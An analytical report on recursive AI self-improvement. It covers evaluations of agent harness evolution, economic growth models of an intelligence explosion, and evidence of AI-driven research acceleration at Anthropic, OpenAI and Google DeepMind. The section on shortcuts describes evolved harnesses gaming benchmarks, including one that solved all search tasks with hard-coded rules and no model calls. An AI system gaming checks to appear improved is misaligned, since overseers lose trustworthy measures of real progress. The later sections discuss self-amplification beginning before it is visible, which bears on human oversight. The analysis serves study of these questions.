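*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of spending the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts in the starting harness. In sequential refinement, the harness stays the same, but each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one. In harness evolution, the model attempts every task once, revises one shared harness and tries again. In harness scaling, the model revises a separate harness for each task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved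 by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, one answer counts | With tests, any of five counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests to show which attempts had worked, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt in the starting harness. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best one worked better.

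The 12.3-point gap in the middle column is less meaningful than it looks. The 82.0 is the chance that at least one of five parallel attempts passes the tests, while the 69.7 for harness evolution comes from a single attempt in the final harness. When both methods get five attempts and any success counts, the gap shrinks to 3 points, although harness evolution still comes last.

A better harness would also help with every future task at no extra search cost, while extra attempts cost money each time. This comparison doesn't count that advantage, so Wang and colleagues also tested evolved harnesses on tasks not used in the search. They found that the gains carried over only to a limited extent.

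However, their version of harness evolution made only four revisions. In the main AIDE² run, only one of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first four steps, so a longer search might have found more. *Evo-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence for this, reporting that two models kept finding better harnesses as their budget grew from 24 to 48 hours. This shows that a longer search beats a shorter one, but not that it beats spending the same amount of computing on extra attempts.

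More searching doesn't always help. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares several methods on held-out tasks, and the method with the most trial runs did not get the best results. Two of the methods produced harnesses that scored lower than the starting one in half of 24 cases, by about ten points in the worst case. The paper's explanation is that lucky improvements and unnoticed damage can build up from round to round and show up only in the final test.

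Harness evolution did much better in long games with unfamiliar rules. Wang and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, revising the harness for each game beat sequential refinement by 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11 per cent on EdgeBench. They point out that these games are hard enough to leave room for improvement and give detailed feedback during play. The harness may also be a good place to store what the agent has learned about the rules, which five independent attempts would each have to rediscover.

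### Shortcuts that look like improvement

A harness can also raise a score by exploiting quirks of a benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gain from an evolved harness into three parts. They first give the original harness as much computing per task as the evolved one uses, and count any improvement as the effect of extra computing. Then they remove from the evolved harness the shortcuts they can find, and count the drop in score as overfitting. The remaining gain is the most that could be general improvement.

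Suppose an evolved harness raises a score from 40 to 70. If the original harness scores 45 with the extra computing, and the evolved one scores 55 without its shortcuts, then 5 of the 30 points gained came from computing, 15 from overfitting and at most 10 from a better harness.

In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54 per cent of the gain and extra computing for 14 per cent. One harness, built for a very small model in a simulated household, solved every task in the search set without calling the model. It had become a 503-line program of fixed rules and lists of where objects are usually found.

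The gain that remains after subtracting the effects of shortcuts and extra computing is an upper limit on the genuine gain, because some shortcuts are hard to spot. In two cases involving repairs to real software, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computing, so the whole gain might have been genuine. However, both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

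These results make improvers harder to compare. If improvers are scored by the gain they produce, one that is quicker to notice that one answer option is usually right will look better than one that repairs the agent's reasoning. The fixed budgets and hidden scoring data in AIDE² guard against some of this. But the ignition test measures both sides with the same grade used to choose the rewrites, so a difference in that grade would still have needed confirmation on fresh tasks.

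### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would have four arms, start every run from a copy of the same working agent, and use the same evaluator and selection rule in every arm.

| Arm | What it is for |
|---|---|
| New improver | The result in question |
| Old improver, same budget | Whether the new one does more with the same resources |
| Old improver, plus the cost of producing the new one | Whether producing it was worthwhile |
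| The unimproved ancestor of the new improver | Whether the loop made it a better improver at all |

The AIDE², MetaRSI and Skill∞ comparisons all include the first two arms, and in the latter two the old improver is also the ancestor. None includes the third arm, which applies the lesson of Wang and colleagues one level up, since running the old improver for extra rounds is the obvious alternative to building a better one.

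The budget should cover everything, including failed proposals and tests of every candidate. Otherwise, two improvers that each make 50 proposals may use very different amounts of resources.

The experimenters should test the final agents on tasks that were not used in the search, give each agent the same amount of compute, and remove any shortcuts. They should also set a target score before the first run, to avoid the ambiguity about 20 and 40 steps.

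The number of runs is the hardest requirement to meet. An experiment needs about 16 runs per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between runs, and about 63 to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size. One full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000, so four arms of 16 runs would cost about $1.4 million, before any final testing. Srikanth and colleagues stopped at three runs per side, citing cost. It would be cheaper to start with a system like Skill∞, because improving one skill takes about nine million tokens and experimenters could repeat it many times.

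The tests should require improvers to improve an improver, as well as ordinary agents or skills, because in STOP some changes that worked on short task programs ruined the improver's own code. The experimenters would score each revised improver by giving it fresh agents to improve. They would then use the highest scorer to produce the next improver and repeat the comparison, testing every generation on copies of the same starting agents.

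## When returned gains compound

Experiments can compare two improvers over a few rounds. To work out what would happen over many more, researchers use growth models from economics. In these models, better AI speeds up research, but each advance is harder to find than the last, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### The threshold

Let A be the level of AI technology, for instance the amount of work an AI system gets done with a given amount of computing. Let R be the research effort that goes into raising it. In a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general,

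growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make technology grow only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls by 43 per cent each time A doubles. To keep growth steady, a laboratory with these values would have to expand its research effort 2.5-fold for every doubling of A.

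Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that R doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists often state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. When growth is steady, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

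Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares two invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 (r = 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, research effort fixed | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| The same, AI doing the research | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Time for ten doublings, research effort fixed | 344 years | 122 years |
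| Time for ten doublings, AI doing the research | 20 years | 5.8 years |

In the first case, the gains compound but progress doesn't accelerate. Putting the improved AI to work on research brings a thousandfold improvement in 20 years instead of 344, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The doublings still continue for ever, whereas in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison a return below one means that progress stalls.

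In the second case, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. Infinitely many of them take 7.7 years in total, so A becomes infinite in the model after 7.7 years.

No real technology can get there. Every calculation takes some time and energy, and a processor can perform only so many operations a second. As technology approaches such a limit, β has to rise, and growth slows again. The model can therefore describe only the period before the limit, and how much acceleration matters depends on how many doublings remain. If ten remain, the loop finishes them in 5.8 years instead of the ten it would need at a steady pace, and the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months. If only three remain, acceleration saves less than five months.

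### Research that needs experiments

The model counts only thinking as an input to research, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) therefore divide the inputs to research into cognitive labour and research compute. Better AI supplies more cognitive labour, but the stock of chips stays the same in the short run.

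The result depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a laboratory minimising its costs changes its ratio of compute to staff when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, the shortage soon limits how much extra researchers can contribute.

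Suppose a laboratory gives labour and compute equal weight, and AI multiplies its labour by 1,000 while its compute stays fixed. The last column applies each value of σ to the favourable case above, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6. In the middle row, γ is the weight of compute, which is one half here.

| σ | Research effort | Condition for lasting acceleration | Length of each doubling relative to the last, in the long run |
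|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times as much | λ > β | 0.87 |
| 1 | 32 times as much | λ(1 − γ) > β | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | Just under twice as much | β < 0 | 1.52 |

Progress still accelerates only in the first row. In the last row, no amount of AI labour can more than double the research effort, so progress eventually slows as it would with a fixed team. The condition β < 0 means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances, so a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

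Progress can also accelerate for a while before a bottleneck slows it. If σ is 0.5 but labour starts with 90 per cent of the weight, the favourable case speeds up until AI has tripled the amount of labour. After that, growth slows because compute is too scarce.

### Is a better system a better designer?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In this model, that capacity could mean either the amount of research a system can do or the quality of the successor it can produce. On the first reading, R rises in proportion to A, and an explosion still depends on whether λ exceeds β. On the second, the thesis already assumes that the rising difficulty won't outweigh the gains. Both readings concern generations, not years, so a chain of machines could satisfy the thesis forever while each doubling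 took 15 per cent longer than the last.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his objections is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it, as playing strength does in chess. If research ability behaved like this, R would grow with the logarithm of A, and the growth rate would eventually fall for any positive β.

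One reply is that a more efficient system can run as more copies. If the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, R may double even though no copy is any smarter. This assumes that quantity can replace quality, and Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The assumption implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

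### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

In 2013, Yudkowsky made the return on cognitive reinvestment the central question and looked to human evolution for evidence. Natural selection kept improving our ancestors' brains without an obvious slowdown, although the selection process itself wasn't improving. In the model, steady progress from a fixed amount of research means that β is close to zero, in which case almost any feedback would make progress accelerate. But selection for intelligence may have intensified as social life became more complicated, and nobody has a scale for measuring an ancestor's A.

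Thorstad cites evidence that ideas about chips have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

But the same figures give a high value of r. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was about five, far above the threshold. Chips never set off an explosion of this kind because people did the research, and their number and ability did not double whenever chips did. Falling research productivity therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on how fast productivity falls compared with how fast AI adds research effort.

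### Can one system do the research?

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet questioned whether AI could supply the research effort at all. He argued that a mind's abilities depend heavily on its body, surroundings and culture. On this view, most of what makes people good at science lies in their civilisation's books, tools and institutions, so a cleverer brain would be a small part of a much larger process. In the model, R would contain many inputs that don't grow with A, and they could hold back progress as a shortage of compute does.

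This objection is stronger against an isolated machine than against AI systems in general. An AI system doing research can read the same papers and use the same software as its human colleagues. But the chips it uses are unavailable to others, so physical inputs are the more serious constraint.

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. He argued that its progress has still been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. That would imply a very low return, but that conclusion depends on how one measures progress. For example, growth in chip density is a straight line when plotted as the number of doublings and an exponential curve when plotted as the number of transistors. A linear count of important discoveries is therefore compatible with either linear or exponential improvement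 in the underlying technology.

### Is software enough?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. This acceleration would be software-only, meaning that the number of chips stays fixed.

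Tadepalli compares published estimates of r for software. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. The other central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so past software progress doesn't settle whether further progress would speed up or slow down.

The main dispute is over compute. Whitfill and Wu looked at wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. From these changes, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

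But the models also grew, so an experiment nearly as large as the latest model's training run became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

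The data, 27 observations with one for each firm and year, are too weak to support one estimate over another. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because that estimate holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

Defenders of the software-only case reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of A halved the compute needed for a useful experiment, both inputs would grow with A, and the threshold would return to r = 1 whatever the value of σ. However, better algorithms also advance the frontier. If useful experiments have to keep up with the latest model, researchers can still run only the same number of them on a fixed stock of chips. The dispute therefore depends on whether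 researchers can learn enough from small experiments to improve large models.

The stock of chips might not stay fixed for long, either. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers two further loops, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it expands chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A bottleneck didn't prevent the singularity if automation spread through the remaining tasks fast enough.

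The results of such a simulation depend on its assumptions, and one of the hardest to check is how fast automation proceeds outside software. In a review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about the effects of automating research alone. They find that automating production would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it by itself.

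### Measuring the present loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists assess how strong the feedback is now. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

Their model separates algorithms from what AI systems can do. Algorithmic efficiency is high if a laboratory needs little training compute to reach a given level of capability. Three kinds of feedback connect the parts:

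- In the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms.
- Existing algorithms affect the search directly, usually by leaving fewer easy improvements to find.
- In the economic loops, more capable models bring in money, which pays for more data and more compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 per cent. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities, so one low elasticity can make the loop weak even if the others are high.

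The links can also weaken as progress continues. If a training run spends 50 hours on each of two processes and AI can speed up only one, a tenfold speedup cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and no further speedup of that process can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help more where results are easy to check, so a spurt in easily tested algorithms might do little for the rest of AI research, or for the economy.

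For their calibration, they leave out the economic loops, which they expect to be slower, and write the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. They estimate the third term at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points to the index. Acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, because 4.5 such increases double it. The simple model has the same condition: AI must double research effort each time technology doubles.

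Cunningham and colleagues estimate the missing term from a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about half. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

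### How firm the conclusion is

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of that rate. The table changes only that rate and keeps their other values.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
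| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough. But 9 per cent is generous. If AI had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be 4 per cent a point, below the threshold in every row. Engineering is also only part of research, so a speed-up in engineering usually raises total research output by less.

Another weakness shifts the conclusion in the opposite direction. The 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, but acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. If the first eight points had each added 4 per cent and the last eight had each added 14, the average would be the same, but the loop would now be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to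 GPT-2 did, but they have no direct measurement of its current value.

The calibration also assumes that a better algorithm is worth as much as an equal increase in training compute. Research cited in the paper suggests that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If compute stopped growing, AI might discover excellent algorithms that need more compute than anyone has. But laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

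Another concern is that easy improvements may run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can't reach the higher branches. This comparison fits the way agents' gains level off in experiments. The limit would matter less if each new model could make harder improvements than the last.

Two of the paper's economists work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a METR note (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

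### A condition for the long run

According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on research in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli uses similar factors to ask whether acceleration would last if recent trends continued.

He distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Doing an automated task better counts as efficiency.

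Acceleration lasts only if progress in AI's efficiency and progress in the range of tasks it can do both have a return above 1. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises total research only about sixfold with Tadepalli's values, because people still have to do the other half. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the ceiling is about 370 times the human level. But widening the range without improving efficiency only spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

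For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff, which gives a return of 1.07. (Both rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year.)

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs, he finds a return of 3.45.

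Both returns are above 1, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a sturdier result. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

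The capability estimate assumes that 96 test tasks, mostly in software, represent all of AI research, and that the pattern of task lengths continues far beyond the longest of those tasks. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so the dispute over the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute remains open even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because they estimate different things. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much an extra point of capability adds to research now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe what would happen eventually, as AI took over nearly all of the work. A loop could be too weak today and still become strong enough later, provided enough easy improvements remained to get it that far.

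### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

The speed of progress doesn't reliably show which side of the threshold a loop is on. In the simple model, a larger constant c makes technology grow faster at every level but leaves λ and β unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. In the favourable case above, the first doubling takes 12 months and the second takes 10.4, a difference that ordinary variation between model releases could easily hide.

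The paper also extends its model to several research organisations. Suppose each of two laboratories gets a return of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Alone, each would fall short of the threshold. If they share what they learn, the combined return is 1.1, and progress across the two can accelerate.

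## AI laboratories as an improvement loop

An AI laboratory is also an improvement loop. Its researchers use the current model to help build the next one, test the result, and then repeat the process with the new model. Each round takes months. A laboratory can change far more than STOP or Hyperagents can, including the weights, the training data, the training code and, if it designs its own hardware, the chips.

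People still control the rest of the loop. They decide what to aim for, which experiments get a large share of the computers, and whether a model is good enough to release. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The improver therefore consists of researchers and a model, and each round replaces the model.

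CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using ordinary tools. Which view is right depends on how much of each gain goes back into improving AI, and the size of one gain is known.

### A faster kernel for training Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs using proposals from Gemini models and an automatic evaluator. One of the programs it improved helps to train Gemini, as Novikov and colleagues reported when they introduced the system in 2025.

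Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. A kernel, a small program for one basic operation on a chip, cuts the matrices into tiles and multiplies those. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

1. The engineers collected matrix shapes from real use and set half of them aside.
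2. Gemini proposed new versions of the rule. AlphaEvolve timed the kernel with each version on the other half of the shapes and built on the versions that did well.
3. On the shapes set aside, the best new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the engineers' rule did.
4. Google used the new rule to train Gemini, and total training time fell by 1 per cent.

The saving is much smaller than the speed-up because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. Since this reduced the total by only 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time before, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent.

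A training run that took 100 days now takes 99 and produces the same model. That speedup alone is like the compiler that compiles itself and gets faster without getting better at optimising. Google gets a better model only if it spends the spare day on more training or experiments. At the rate of 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues use, 1 per cent more compute would add less than a tenth of a point to the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming it is worth as much as a 1 per cent better algorithm. No test could detect the effect of so small a gain on the next model's skill at writing kernels.

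Saving people's time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken engineers months. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and it simplified a circuit in a forthcoming chip. The researchers call the gains moderate and say that such gains take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

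Independent savings in training time multiply, so 69 savings of 1 per cent would halve it, and a large laboratory may well find that many. Outsiders cannot track each saving, so the evidence for the loop as a whole comes from totals that the laboratories publish.

### What the laboratories count

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared programs in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

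Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of the work that people still do. If the eightfold rise applies to each contributor, they now merge eight lines for every one they used to merge, of which Claude writes at least 6.4 and the contributor up to 1.6. People could therefore be writing more code themselves than before. Someone also has to check all this code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck.

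Kwa (2026) estimates how eight times as much code affects research output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and finds that a researcher's output more than doubles in every economic model he tries. In a simple model of this kind, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output if everything else stays the same. But if Claude takes twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, eight times the code does only four times the work, and output only doubles. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

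In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of projects that Claude leads can rise without Claude taking over any from people. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and the laboratory adds 35 small ones for Claude to lead because they have become easy to try. Claude's share goes from zero to 26 per cent, but people lead as many projects as before. Whether research has sped up depends on what the 35 projects find. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation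 is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. That forecast covers who leads the work but not how fast research progresses.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is a system that could choose its own research questions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

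According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents and doesn't mean that the agents could replace three researchers.

Spending rose even faster. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers chose to spend far more on the new model, which is some evidence that it was more useful for research. But the chart doesn't measure how much more research the laboratory produced.

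### Taking part in research and recursive gain

These figures show that models take part in building their successors. This meets Sunehag's first condition for recursive gain, provided the models' work made a difference to the result. The second condition is harder to meet. It requires the new model to get more improvement from the same work than the old model did.

A laboratory can speed up without its AI becoming better at improving AI. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points on a capability index in a year, with 100 researchers and $10 million spent on agents. The next year it gains 20 points with the same researchers and $200 million spent on agents. Progress per year and per researcher has doubled, but each dollar spent on agents now buys a tenth as much. The newer model might be better at improving AI but face harder problems, or the laboratory might have run many more copies of an equally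 good model.

To find out, the laboratory could run a fork comparison like the ignition test. Two matched teams would try to improve the same model, one with help from last year's model and the other with help from this year's. Full-size training runs would make this extremely expensive, but small models might be enough. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from checking whether progress has sped up and whether the laboratory's other inputs can explain the speedup.

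### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for that evidence inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

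The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

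METR could also use scores from models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi acknowledges, someone looking only at the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. If an index normally rises by 14 points a year and one model adds a one-time 6 points, growth that year is 1.4 times the normal rate, then returns to 14 points the next year.

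The unreleased models make this explanation harder to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had given an acceleration of 1.7 in its technical card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

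*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

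The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work. METR says Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. But it also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

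METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone.

Staff estimates of their own speed-up are much higher. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be unaided, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people gave the answers with little thought and a company doesn't move 12 times as fast just because each employee does. In May, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its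 staff survey little help in judging the risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The strongest evidence for the 80 per cent may be hidden from the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but it says the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed.

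Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Since he has access to all the data, this suggests that removing the redactions would not settle how large the speed-up is.

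### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, but two months later METR reported a doubling. The results differ partly because METR's data was newer, as one of the unreleased models was still in training in September. Most of the remaining difference arises because the two figures are based on different comparisons.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the growth of test scores with their growth in an earlier period. The two methods can give different answers for the same laboratory. Suppose a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year on a test. The remaining problems are harder, so it would now gain only 8 points a year without AI, but it gains 16 with AI.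 Its progress is 1.6 times as fast as it was before and twice as fast as it would be without AI.

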